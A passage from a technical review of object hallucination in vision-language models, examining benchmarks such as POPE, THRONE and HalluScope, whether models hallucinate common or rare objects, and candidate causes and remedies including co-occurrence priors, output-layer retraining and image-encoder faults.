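Label errors may account for some of the seemingly large room for improvement in the adversarial scores. Li and colleagues labelled A-OKVQA and GQA with SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool, and nobody seems to have rechecked those labels by hand. When they also used SEEM's labels for COCO, MiniGPT-4's adversarial F1 dropped from 71 to 63. They attribute the drop to SEEM's finer segmentation, which they say makes the questions harder, but errors by SEEM would also lower scores. On COCO alone, with Neuhaus and Hein's corrected labels, Wang and Lai measured an average accuracy of 94.6%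 for Qwen3-VL-8B across the three versions. LLaVA-1.5 reached an F1 of 90.6 on the same questions, up from 85.8 on the original ones.

That leaves limited room for a change in training data to show an effect on COCO, especially on the random version, which Neuhaus and Hein suggest is saturated. They recommend adding harder tests such as DASH-B, which has the same design but more difficult negative questions. All these scores are for open models, so they don't show how the strongest commercial models would do.

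### THRONE tests free descriptions

A model can answer a direct question about an object correctly and still get the same object wrong in a description. *THRONE* calls errors in open-ended answers Type I hallucinations and errors in answers to a specific question with fixed options Type II. CHAIR measures Type I and POPE measures Type II.

To measure Type I hallucinations without CHAIR's word matching, *THRONE* gives a model 5,000 COCO photographs and asks for a detailed description of each. A separate language model then reads each description, without the image, and answers whether it implies the presence of each of the 80 object categories, such as person, banana or truck. Three sizes of this language model each answer three wordings of the question, and the test ignores a category for an image unless all nine answers agree. As a result, when a description calls a fruit stall inviting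 to "shoppers", *THRONE* doesn't count it as mentioning people, whereas CHAIR does. By human judgment, 96% of the hallucinations that *THRONE* reported were real, compared with 91% for CHAIR.

The final score weights precision more heavily than recall, but the test reports both, so it also measures how often descriptions leave objects out. It also reports averages that weight every category equally, so hair dryers count as much as people. LLaVA-1.5 mentioned 61.0% of the labelled objects overall but 56.4% when every category counted equally, which suggests that it left out less common objects more often. Several of the other ten models showed no gap or a small one in the opposite direction.

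The rank correlation between *THRONE* and POPE over the 11 models was only 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order. LLaVA-1.5 had a much higher F1 on POPE than an earlier LLaVA (86.1 against 73.0) but a lower main *THRONE* score (66.8 against 76.5). Li and colleagues had reported close agreement between POPE answers and captions, because InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects that it denied on POPE. But models rarely mention a typical absent object anyway. Wang and Lai instead took objects that LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL had wrongly named in descriptions and asked the same model about each one separately. The models denied between 44% and 62% of them. A training change that improves POPE scores may therefore do little for descriptions, which is why *THRONE* reports both kinds of score for its own training experiment on LLaVA.

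*THRONE* also criticizes POPE for asking about at most 12 of the 80 categories in each image. LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7% on POPE-C, a version that asks about all 80, and *THRONE* concludes that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. But much of the drop occurs because more of the questions are about absent objects. A hypothetical model that confirms every present object and wrongly says yes to 5% of absent ones would have a precision of about 95% if asked about equal numbers of each. In an image with 4 categories present and 76 absent, the same model would give 4 correct yes answers and about 4 wrong ones, for a precision of about 50%. Asking about every category reveals more hallucinations per image, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong more often per question.

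### Longer lists of objects

Several tests go beyond COCO's 80 categories. *THRONE* has a second version based on Objects365, a 365-category collection the tested models had not trained on. Averaged by category, LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 69.9% on COCO to 53.9% on Objects365, and its recall fell from 56.4% to 34.3%. The drop is consistent with models doing worse on less familiar objects, but the images and labels also changed, and any unlabelled object a model mentioned would have lowered its precision.

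*What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (2025) uses the same 365 categories for yes-or-no questions and picks the absent objects that models seem most likely to hallucinate. The F1 of InternVL3-8B ranged from 82 to 69 depending on how the test chose the absent objects, so these questions leave models more room to improve than POPE's do. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) adds objects found by a detector, so it is not limited to a fixed list. But both tests look for absent objects that are plausible in the scene, and these are often common, so a longer list does not by itself put many rare objects into the questions.

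Even AMBER's 337 object types leave out many of the objects that models hallucinate. Wang and Lai checked every noun in Qwen3-VL's descriptions of 500 AMBER images, using two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 as judges. Both runs agreed on 312 hallucinations. Of these, 153, or about half, were objects outside AMBER's vocabulary, so the official score would have missed them.

A fixed vocabulary can also make a remedy look better than it is. Wang and Lai's method, CLOSE, blocks suspicious objects while the model is writing. In one kitchen picture, it stopped Qwen3-VL from writing "toaster", and the model wrote "blender" instead. The picture had no blender either, but blenders aren't on COCO's list, so the official count of hallucinations went down. Over the 500 AMBER images, blocking only words in the official vocabulary raised the number of hallucinations outside it from 153 to 210.

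CLOSE also had trouble with rare objects that were in the image. One of its four warning signals, novelty, compares the model's internal state when it writes an object's name with the ten most similar states from earlier images, and treats an unusual state as a sign of hallucination. Rare objects also produce unusual states. Wang and Lai counted a category as rare if it came up at most five times in a test run. On AMBER, such categories made up 5% to 8% of all mentions, depending on the model, but 29% to 50% of the mentions that the novelty signal rated most suspicious. Of those suspicious mentions of rare objects, 52% to 67% named something that was in the image.

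On COCO, rare categories made up only 6% to 16% of the most suspicious mentions, so a developer who tested the signal there could easily overlook the problem. Combining the signal with the other three lowered the share on AMBER to 13% to 23%. Categories count as rare here if they appear rarely in the models' own descriptions, so the result doesn't show that gaps in training data cause hallucination. It does show how a remedy for hallucination could make models miss rare objects more often.

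### What a suitable test would contain

A test of the coverage claim would need questions about present and absent objects at every level of frequency in the tested model's instruction data. People would have to confirm that the absent objects really are absent. The test would also need to record how large and central each present object is, because otherwise a low score on rare objects might only reflect their size. Misses and hallucinations should be scored separately at each level of frequency, for both free descriptions and yes-or-no questions.

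None of the tests above meets all these conditions, and there doesn't seem to be a published test that does. LVIS has much of the data such a test would need. Researchers already use it to test how well vision-language models locate objects. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025), for example, does so with 19,626 test images and all 1,203 categories. A yes-or-no test could ask about a category only in images where the LVIS annotations mark it as present or absent.

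Such a test would have weaknesses. LVIS relabels COCO's photographs, and many models have trained on these, though not necessarily with questions about the rare objects in them. LVIS also has at most ten training images for each rare category, and test images are probably scarce too, so a score for any single rare object would be unreliable. Testers would have to pool the answers over the 337 rare categories and compare them with answers about common objects of similar size.

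## Do models hallucinate common objects or rare ones?

When vision-language models report an object that isn't in an image, it is usually a common object or one that often appears with the other things in the scene. Models seem to recognize rare objects less reliably when they are present, although there is less evidence for this.

### The objects that models add to captions

The first evidence comes from Li and colleagues, in the 2023 paper that introduced POPE. Most early instruction data used COCO photographs, so they suspected that models would hallucinate the objects that appear most often in COCO. They had four models caption photographs from COCO's validation set and compared the hallucinated objects with a ranking of COCO's 80 categories by frequency.

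Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of an image's hallucinated objects that belong to the $k$ most frequent categories, averaged over images:

$$\text{HR}_A@k = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{Hit}@k(i)}{\text{Hallucinated}(i)}$$

$\text{Hallucinated}(i)$ is the number of hallucinated objects in the caption of image $i$, and $\text{Hit}@k(i)$ is how many of them are in the top $k$. Suppose a model adds a chair and a toaster to one image and a person to another. If chairs and people are in the top ten and toasters aren't, the two ratios are 1/2 and 1, and the hit ratio, which is their average, is 0.75. The average can only include images with at least one hallucination, because the ratio is undefined for the rest.

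A second version, $\text{HR}_C$, uses only images that contain a particular object, such as a dining table, and ranks the other categories by how often they appear with it.

| Model | Ten most frequent categories | Thirty most frequent | Ten that most often accompany a dining table |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
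| MiniGPT-4 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

About half of the hallucinated objects were in the ten most frequent categories. If models picked absent objects evenly from all 80 categories, that share would be about 13%. The 40 least frequent categories together accounted for only 20% to 27% of all hallucinations.

Models can hallucinate common objects more often than rare ones and still be more reliable when they name common objects. In an invented set of 100 photographs, 50 contain a person and one contains a hair dryer. A model reports a person in 55 photographs and is wrong five times, and it reports a hair dryer in two and is wrong once. Five of its six hallucinations are people, and it reports a person in 10% of the photographs without one, compared with 1% for hair dryers. But 91% of its mentions of people are correct, and only half of its mentions of hair dryers are. Li and colleagues' result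 is about how often absent objects appear in captions, so models could still be wrong more often when they name rare objects.

COCO's frequencies are also only a stand-in for frequencies in the instruction data. An object that is common in COCO is probably common in a model's other training data too, so the hit ratio doesn't show which data are responsible.

The count also ignores hallucinated objects outside COCO's 80 categories, which probably exaggerates the share of common ones. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, tried to include them. In 100 captions by LLaVA, the usual word matching found only 59% of the objects mentioned, whereas a language model found all of them, with few false detections. For objects outside COCO's list, four vision-language models voted on whether each was in the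 image. In a manual check of 259 such objects, the vote was right 93% of the time.

Datta and Sundararaman then measured how close in meaning each hallucinated object's name is to the names of COCO's three most frequent categories and of the objects actually in the image. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity across five models from 2023 was 0.47 to 0.52 for the nearest frequent category and 0.30 to 0.40 for the nearest object in the image. They conclude that the models tend to name COCO's most frequent objects outright.

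This comparison is lopsided because a hallucinated object can be identical to a frequent category but never to an object in the image. Changing the number of frequent categories gives better evidence. The similarity mostly levelled off after three, which suggests that a few objects account for much of the effect. Hallucinated objects outside COCO's list were less similar to the frequent categories. It is hard to say whether the frequent categories influenced these hallucinations at all, since there is no baseline for the similarity between two arbitrary object names.

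*Understanding and Evaluating Hallucinations in 3D Visual Language Models* (2025) examines two models that describe 3D scans of rooms instead of photographs, and links their hallucinations to objects that appear in a large share of the scanned scenes.

### Common overall or common in the scene?

An object can be common across the whole dataset or only in a certain kind of scene. The two are hard to separate using Li and colleagues' numbers. In images with a dining table, more than half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten categories that most often accompany one. The proportion was 0.52 to 0.59 for chairs and 0.60 to 0.76 for cars. But people and chairs are frequent throughout COCO and also often appear with tables, so the ten most common categories overall probably overlap with the ten that most often accompany a table.

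The negative questions in POPE allow a more direct comparison, because every model must answer about each chosen object. The table shows how often two of the 2023 models wrongly answered yes, calculated from the accuracy and recall that Li and colleagues report.

| Model | Random absent objects | Most frequent absent objects | Absent objects that often accompany those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 16% | 31% | 45% |
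| MiniGPT-4 | 27% | 46% | 50% |

Both models did worse on frequent objects than on random ones, and worst on objects that often appear with those in the image. Qwen3-VL-8B's scores in the previous section follow the same order, with much lower error rates. But POPE picks the co-occurring objects by raw co-occurrence count, so they are often frequent objects too.

HalluScope, the test in *When Prompts Override Vision*, corrects for this. It chooses absent objects by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two objects appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

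$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

For example, in a hypothetical collection of 1,000 photographs, 20 show baseball bats, 500 show people and 10 show baseball caps. Of the 20 photographs with bats, 19 also show people and 8 show caps. By raw count, bats appear more often with people than with caps. But the PMI of bat and person is only $\log 1.9 \approx 0.6$, while that of bat and cap is $\log 40 \approx 3.7$, so caps are much more closely associated with bats even though they are rarer than people.

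HalluScope adds up these scores over the objects in an image and uses the absent object with the highest total in a question. For one photograph of a baseball game, the questions are about a bat (present), a statue (a random absent object) and a baseball cap (the associated absent object). The test has two sets of 3,000 images, one with candidate objects from COCO's labels and the other with candidates from an object detector. The error rates below are for the models before any extra training.

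| Model | Present objects denied | Random absent objects reported | Associated absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5% | 11% | 42% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 7% | 3% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 5% | 19% |

The models made three to five times as many errors on associated objects as on random ones. Because PMI discounts objects that are common everywhere, this suggests that models can easily hallucinate an object that fits the scene even if it isn't especially frequent. The comparison between models is less certain. *When Prompts Override Vision* used Qwen2-VL to help settle uncertain labels in the test, which may have improved that model's score.

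The low error rate on present objects is weak evidence about errors on rare ones. HalluScope chooses the present object most closely associated with the absent one, so a model may be able to guess the right answer from the rest of the scene. The object also has to pass a check by an object detector or Qwen2-VL, and this check may remove the small and unusual objects that models are most likely to miss.

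The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of object. HalluScope also asks questions that assume the associated absent object is present, such as one about the logo on the batter's cap. LLaVA-1.5 pointed out the false assumption only 6% of the time, although it answered correctly 58.5% of the time when asked directly whether such objects were present. Qwen2.5-VL pointed out the assumption 64% of the time, and the newer Qwen3-VL 82%.

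Models can also hallucinate rare objects. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) searched a huge collection of web images for groups of similar pictures that led a model to report the same absent object. They covered 380 types of object, including some of the least common in a large labelled dataset. PaliGemma, an open model, reported a ptarmigan, a mountain bird, in pictures of bare mountainsides, and a fireboat in pictures of water cannons. Other reported objects had no obvious connection to the scene, such as leopards in pictures of beads.

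Augustin and colleagues were searching for failures, so the more than 19,000 groups they found don't show whether models hallucinate rare objects more or less often than common ones. They also named the object each time they asked their question. A model describing a mountainside in its own words probably wouldn't mention a ptarmigan, but it might agree that there is one if asked.

### Do LLaVA-1.5's wrong answers involve rare objects?

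Song and colleagues conclude that rare ("tail") entities account for most of LLaVA-1.5's failures on POPE and MME, which seems to be the opposite of Li and colleagues' conclusion. They ranked the questions the model got wrong by how common their words, objects or object pairs are in its instruction data, then examined the rarer half. This half spans more than 99% of all distinct words, objects and pairs and, on average, 68.65% of the training examples.

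The figures don't support that conclusion. Splitting the failures at the midpoint by object frequency puts half of them in the rarer group by definition, and that group covers nearly all the names because nearly all names are rare. For objects, the rarer half covers 99.83% of the names on one test and 99.71% on the other. The more common half involves only the most frequent 0.17% to 0.29% of names, which would be the top 17 to 29 on a list of 10,000 objects. The same figures could support the claim that a tiny group of very common objects accounts for half of the errors.

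The 68.65% is an average over words, objects and pairs on both tests. For objects alone, the shares are 51% and 60%. If LLaVA-1.5's failures were distributed over objects in the same proportions as its training data, the rarer half would correspond to 50% of the data. The failures therefore lean slightly toward common objects, assuming that these percentages count matches between objects and examples. Song and colleagues find that tail objects make up only 10% of the whole dataset, so most of the data behind the "rarer half" must involve objects that they classify as head elsewhere.

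None of this gives an error rate, because the test makers chose which objects to ask about. Comparing the failures with the questions LLaVA-1.5 answered correctly is more useful. Song and colleagues do this in an appendix, where they report average positions in the frequency ranking, with higher numbers for rarer objects or pairs.

| Test | What they ranked | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Difference |
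|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Objects | 842 | 1,035 | 23% |
| MME | Object pairs | 71,123 | 79,104 | 11% |
| POPE | Objects | 319 | 336 | 5% |
| POPE | Object pairs | 27,457 | 30,989 | 13% |

On both tests, wrong answers involve rarer objects, pairs and words than right answers do. This supports the weak claim that models do worse on objects the data cover poorly, but the differences are small and have no error bars. Neither test reaches far into the tail. Song and colleagues' graphs show roughly 80,000 object names, so a head made up of 2% of them would contain about 1,600, and even the average position for wrong answers on MME is within that range.

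The ranking also includes objects in the image that the question isn't about. MME covers 14 kinds of task, so many of the failures on it may be unrelated to whether an object is present.

A further problem with POPE is that the analysis combines wrong yes answers with wrong no answers. If LLaVA-1.5 tends to report common objects that are absent and deny rare objects that are present, these tendencies would shift the average position of its failures in opposite directions. That might explain why the difference for objects on POPE is only 17 places. Separate averages for the two kinds of error would test this.

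### A whisk mistaken for a fork

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision Language Models*, drew red boxes around five objects in an image and asked models to name each one from a list of 50 categories. Every boxed object is present, so a wrong answer both misses the real object and reports another in its place. In one example, GPT-4V recognized a whisk beside a knife when the question mentioned a whisk, but called the whisk a fork when it had to name the objects itself.

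On images outside the usual training sets, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.6 named 63% of the objects correctly when all five objects in an image belonged to the same category, but only 8% when each belonged to a different category. GPT-4o named 80% and 54% correctly.

Chen and colleagues then examined LLaVA's errors. The model was more likely to misname objects from categories that are less frequent in COCO, and the wrong names it gave tended to be those of frequent categories. Together, these two tendencies would reconcile Li and colleagues' results with Song and colleagues'.

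Part of this could arise without any preference for common objects. If a model mostly misnames the rarer categories on a list, a wrong category picked at random will usually be more common than the right one. A stronger test would compare the frequency of the wrong names with that of all 50 options. Chen and colleagues also found that the model favored categories near the beginning of the list, so not every wrong choice reflects the training data.

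Repetition also influences hallucination. When the first four objects belonged to one category and the fifth to another, LLaVA models almost always gave the fifth the same name as the others, even when they were given the correct answers for the first four. Their accuracy on the fifth object was nearly zero, compared with 23% when they were asked about that object alone.

"Less frequent" also has a narrow meaning in this study. The 50 categories are the most common kinds of object in the source datasets, so none are truly rare. Chen and colleagues also excluded objects whose boxes cover less than 1% of the image. In *MINER*'s collection of easily overlooked objects, 57% of the boxes are smaller than that, and *MINER* reports a median box size of 0.65% of the image.

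Surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found that errors had no statistical relationship with the size of an individual object, but did with the total area of all objects of its category in the image. A single jar among many jars was easier to name than a jar on its own. The test left out the smallest objects, so this result doesn't rule out size as a reason why models miss objects in the background.

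### Do the two patterns fit together?

The results are compatible because they are about different objects. In a kitchen photograph with a whisk but no fork, a model can report a fork and miss the whisk. Li and colleagues' hit ratio counts only the fork, while an analysis of missed objects counts only the whisk.

The evidence that models hallucinate common objects is much stronger than the evidence that they miss rare ones. Models from 2023 to 2025 wrongly report objects that are frequent or fit the scene more often than random ones, both in captions and when answering yes-or-no questions. The evidence that they miss rare objects consists mainly of Song and colleagues' small differences in position and Chen and colleagues' results on fairly common categories. The *THRONE* results point the same way for LLaVA-1.5, but not for several other models. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026)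 cites three studies in which performance dropped sharply on rare categories, though the drop may include both missed and hallucinated objects.

If both patterns are real, the strong claim about coverage is even harder to defend for hallucination. The objects that models hallucinate most often, such as people and chairs, are among those the data cover best, so a gap in the data would have to cause these errors less directly.

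## How could gaps in the data cause hallucination, and what else could?

A vision-language model can answer a question about an object by finding it in the picture or by guessing from the rest of the scene. The main argument about coverage is that instruction data teach a model to guess about objects that rarely appear in the data's questions. In rival explanations, the fault lies in the image encoder, the data used to train it, or a training objective that rewards plausible text.

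LLaVA offers a rough way to distinguish these causes. Its vision encoder stays frozen during instruction tuning, so gaps in the instruction data can't explain a fault in the encoder. They could explain a fault in the language model, although other causes could too.

### From missing questions to guessing

In the proposed explanation, the training questions rarely cover some objects, so the model gets little practice recognizing them, especially when they are small or partly hidden. The model also learns which objects tend to appear together, because this helps it predict the words of many answers. When someone later asks about a neglected object and the visual evidence is weak, the model answers by guessing from context. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) had already named co-occurrence as a main factor in object hallucination, along with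 the model's uncertainty and the object's position in the answer.

The training objective makes guessing cheap. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that a model can ignore the image and still come close to the minimum training loss. On average, the most that looking at the image can save is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer $A$, given either the question $Q$ alone or the question and the image $V$. If the question almost gives the answer away, there is little left to save.

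Learning to recognize an object in pictures usually reduces the loss less when the object is rare. In a hypothetical dataset, 80 of 100 descriptions of dinner tables mention a fork, and 2 of 100 descriptions of bathrooms mention a hair dryer. A model that ignores the pictures and learns only these frequencies has an average loss of 0.72 bits per picture on the fork and 0.14 bits on the hair dryer. A model that could always tell from the picture whether the description mentions the object would have no loss on either. Learning to recognize forks therefore reduces the loss per picture about five times as much as learning to recognize hair dryers.

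*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* reports that, for 46% of its questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image, which is evidence that questions give answers away. The 46% is a generous count, because five models have five chances to guess right. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points across the ten subject areas tested. LLaVA-1.5 made few errors on present objects and random absent ones in the HalluScope test, so it clearly doesn't ignore pictures altogether. The argument is more useful for explaining why a model might learn to see some objects much better than others.

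### One mechanism for both errors

The same combination of guessing and looking can produce either a hallucination or a miss. Suppose that a model combines the two by Bayes' rule:

$$\text{odds after looking} = \text{odds from context} \times \text{strength of visual evidence}$$

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the visual features are if the object is present than if it is absent. The numbers in this table are only illustrative.

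| | A fork that is absent from a table | A hair dryer that is present in a bathroom |
|---|---|---|
| Odds from context | 4 to 1 (80%) | 1 to 49 (2%) |
| Visual evidence | 1 to 3 | 20 to 1 |
| Probability of "yes" after looking | 57% | 29% |
| Probability with much stronger evidence | 7% (1 to 50) | 91% (500 to 1) |

In both cases, the evidence favors the correct answer but is too weak to outweigh the expectations set by the context. If the model gives the likelier answer, it reports the absent fork and denies the hair dryer that is present. With stronger evidence and the same expectations, it gets both right.

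A strong prior isn't a fault in itself. If the odds are accurate, 57% of such tables have a fork, and "yes" is more likely to be right than "no". The errors are avoidable when the prior doesn't match real scenes, or when the model extracts less evidence than the picture contains.

A gap in coverage could distort a model's expectations, but mostly by making it miss objects that are present. Suppose hair dryers are in 6% of the bathrooms but the training text mentions them in only 2%. A model that expects them 2% of the time could miss one that is there. If it expected them 6% of the time, the same evidence would give a 56% probability and the correct answer. Leaving forks out of the training text would also make a model less inclined to report them.

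If gaps in object coverage cause hallucination, then, they must do so mainly by leaving the model with weak visual evidence. A model that has seldom needed to examine a table setting may not have learned to tell whether a fork is there. How often the right answer depends on checking for a fork matters more than how often the data mention forks, so a shortage of questions whose answer is no could have a large effect.

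Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, found that context contributes to both errors. For each object, they had GPT-4 list things that often accompany it, used a detector to find photographs with and without each cue, and asked models about the object. Llama-3.2 recognized fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It falsely reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes as in random pictures.

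Hosseini and colleagues found substantial effects in all five models they tested, including Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026. GPT-4o-mini recognized 88% of COCO objects when the accompanying cue was present and 68% when it wasn't, and cues made it hallucinate 26 times as often. These figures are close to a worst case because the study kept only the most influential cue for each object. The results also don't show that instruction data taught the models to rely on these cues.

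### Masking objects in training photographs

If context can override what a model sees, covering an object should often leave the model's answer unchanged. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built POPEv2 to test this in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*. They took 500 photographs from COCO's training set, covered one object in each with a black rectangle, and asked the model whether the object was in the original and whether it was in the masked copy.

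LLaVA-1.5-7B confirmed 95% of the visible objects but rejected only 49% of the masked ones. LLaVA-NeXT-7B rejected 66% and Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 78%. A larger language model didn't reliably help. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL rejected 64%, while the 2-billion-parameter version rejected 94%. The small model was also more likely to answer "no" in general, and it missed 12% of the visible objects, compared with 5% for the large one.

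POPEv2 hides objects behind black rectangles, which leaves little visual evidence of whether the object is there, so a model's answer mostly reflects the context. This makes it a good test of how much a model relies on context, but a "yes" isn't always unreasonable. A person who saw a leash running into a black rectangle might also say that there was a dog. Annotators confirmed that the masked objects were no longer visible, but this doesn't establish that people would answer "no". Hosseini and colleagues avoided black shapes by deleting the image tokens that covered an object, and models still often reported the object.

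POPEv2 also tests objects that the training data probably cover well. Each masked object took up 5% to 25% of its picture, so the bicycle in LLaVA's garage photograph was far too small to qualify. LLaVA-1.5 did better on similar pictures made from COCO's validation set, which it had not trained on. Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 overfits to patterns in its training data. If so, training tied these objects too closely to their scenes, which is almost the opposite of a coverage gap.

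False answers in the training data are an unlikely explanation. When Li, Zhou and colleagues checked a sample of LLaVA-1.5's training captions with CHAIR, they found almost no hallucinated objects. The model still hallucinated considerably when it described the same photographs.

### Information that the model has but doesn't use

Li, Zhou and colleagues next looked for where the model loses information about what is in the picture. They trained simple classifiers called linear probes to tell from LLaVA-1.5-7B's internal states whether a photograph contained a dog. Of 177 photographs in which they had masked a dog, the probes correctly classified about 95% or more as having no dog, depending on the layer, while the model's own answers were right for 81%. They concluded that the bias is mainly in the output layer, which turns the model's final internal state into probabilities for the next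 word.

The experiment doesn't establish that. It tested only dogs, and the right answer for every test picture was "no", so a probe biased toward "no" would have scored well. The probes also averaged the states of many tokens, but the output layer uses only the last token's state, and the information might never have reached that token.

The probes had another advantage over LLaVA: they learned from thousands of photographs, half with dogs and half without. Their success may be due to this balanced training on a single object, which would fit the coverage account well.

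In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. LLaVA-1.5-7B named the right category 23% of the time when it answered freely. Its best score, 48%, came from comparing the probabilities it gave to all the category names. A linear probe on its last layer reached 77%.

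Zhang, Unell and colleagues then trained only LLaVA's connector on ImageNet photographs and their category names, and the model's own accuracy rose to 86%. Its accuracy on a category also correlated strongly with how often that category appeared in the training data. They conclude that the model encodes the necessary information but can express it only after enough training.

This is some of the best evidence that a probe can succeed despite a coverage gap. A model may encode what a hair dryer looks like without having learned to link those features to the words. But the experiment tested whether models could name objects that were present, so it explains misses better than hallucinations. It also required the exact category name, so some answers marked wrong may have been correct but too general, such as "dog" for a Samoyed.

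Other researchers have found that models hold information they don't use, but place the failure before the output layer. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten models pictures of things such as a blue banana and asked about the color. In most models, the internal states distinguished the blue banana from a yellow one about equally well whether the model answered "blue" or "yellow". LLaVA-1.5-7B was an exception, as its internal states for the two bananas differed about 20% more when it answered correctly.

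They also replaced a model's internal states partway through with those from a picture of an ordinary banana. Replacing the states of all tokens changed 60% to 84% of the answers from the color in the picture to the usual one, while replacing only the last token's state changed at most 1%. At that depth, the information that decides the answer is still in the image tokens, so the failure could occur in any of the later layers.

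*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses POPE's adversarial questions to identify, in each of five models, a group of components that contributes to hallucination. Suppressing these components reduced object hallucination by up to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

To estimate how common such failures are, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, used probes to check whether a model had encoded both the object in a question and its correct color, material or shape. They estimated that LLaVA-1.6-7B had encoded both in 84% of its errors and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 70%, with lower bounds of 78% and 61%. Strengthening the model's attention to the object corrected these errors at twice the rate of other errors. But all the questions were about objects that were present, so the percentages may not apply to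 hallucinated objects.

These findings show where a model fails to use visual evidence. Because instruction tuning affects all the layers involved, the findings are compatible with the coverage account, but they don't show that coverage gaps caused the failures. A model could have learned that bananas are yellow from the text that trained its language model, before it processed any images.

### Retraining only the output layer

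Li, Zhou and colleagues used their conclusion about the output layer to design a remedy, Obliviate. They first had the model describe photographs from its own training data and compared the descriptions with the training captions to find hallucinated objects. From each faulty description they took the phrase containing the object, such as "the room also contains a TV", because the opening words help to prompt the error. They then retrained the output layer to make these phrases less likely while still producing correct answers:

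$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}} + \alpha \sum \log p(\text{hallucinated phrase})$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{correct}}$ is the usual training loss on correct answers. Reducing the second term lowers the probability of the hallucinated phrases, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.02 worked best for LLaVA-1.5-7B, while 0.05 sometimes made its answers repetitive. Obliviate changes about 2% of the model's parameters. For LLaVA-1.5, it used 12,000 hallucinated captions and 36,000 other examples.

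The table shows the results on POPEv2. The last column is calculated from the reported scores.

| Model | Masked objects rejected, before | After | Visible objects denied, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 49% | 84% | 5% | 18% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 66% | 80% | 7% | 14% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 78% | 90% | 4% | 8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 64% | 90% | 5% | 15% |

All four models rejected more of the masked objects, but they also missed more of the visible ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B's misses more than tripled. Its overall accuracy on this test still rose from 72% to 83%, but part of that gain came from answering "no" more often.

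Obliviate had less effect on the free descriptions of newer models. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses with a hallucinated object fell from 46.7% to 34.7%, but Qwen2-VL-7B's fell only from 15.7% to 15.3%.

The output layer seems to be a good place to intervene. When Li, Zhou and colleagues retrained only that layer of LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the model's F1 on POPEv2 rose from 81.9 to 83.4, but when they retrained the whole model, it fell to 80.4. This doesn't prove that the fault started in the output layer, because making "yes" or "TV" less likely at the last step can compensate for a bias that arose anywhere earlier in the model.

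Obliviate also adds no photographs and no questions about neglected objects. Its results therefore suggest that developers can reduce hallucination without filling coverage gaps. Coverage gaps could still be one of the causes, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause of a problem.

### Faults in the image encoder

Hallucinations might also arise because the encoder misses details or because the connector fails to match visual features with the right words, as *From Pixels to Tokens* (2024) suggests.

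Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Pretrained Vision-Language (CLIP) Models*, tested CLIP without a language model attached. They gave it 1,500 photographs, each with one correct caption and 27 altered ones. Most of the altered captions mentioned one to three objects that weren't in the photograph, and the rest left out objects or changed details. A widely used version of CLIP ranked the correct caption first for only 19% of the photographs, and the higher-resolution version used in LLaVA-1.5 did so for 23%, compared with 3.6% expected from random guessing.

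They attribute this to CLIP's original training, which compares the correct caption with captions of other, usually very different pictures. CLIP can pick the correct caption there without detecting whether there is a fork on the table. After extra training on altered captions, the version used in LLaVA-1.5 ranked the correct caption first 89% of the time.

The improved encoder helped LLaVA-1.5 much less. Liu, Ji and colleagues retrained the whole model with this encoder and tested it on POPE-style questions about three image collections. F1 rose from 86.4 to 87.9 on COCO, from 79.2 to 82.7 on Flickr30K and from 80.2 to 82.0 on NoCaps, which includes objects outside COCO's categories. The model also missed more objects, with misses on Flickr30K rising from 3% to 12%. The share of its free descriptions of COCO photographs that contained a hallucination fell only from 56.4% to 55.0%.

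The caption test seems to exaggerate the encoder's role in LLaVA's errors. It compares a single summary of the image with CLIP's summary of the caption. LLaVA doesn't use CLIP's text encoder, and instead of the image summary it uses the grid of image features, which may contain details that the summary omits.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested the parts of LLaVA separately. They gave its language model a written list of the objects in each photograph and asked it POPE's questions. The 7-billion-parameter version answered at least 99.7% correctly, compared with 85% to 87% when LLaVA used the photographs. They concluded that the encoder or the connector must cause most hallucinations.

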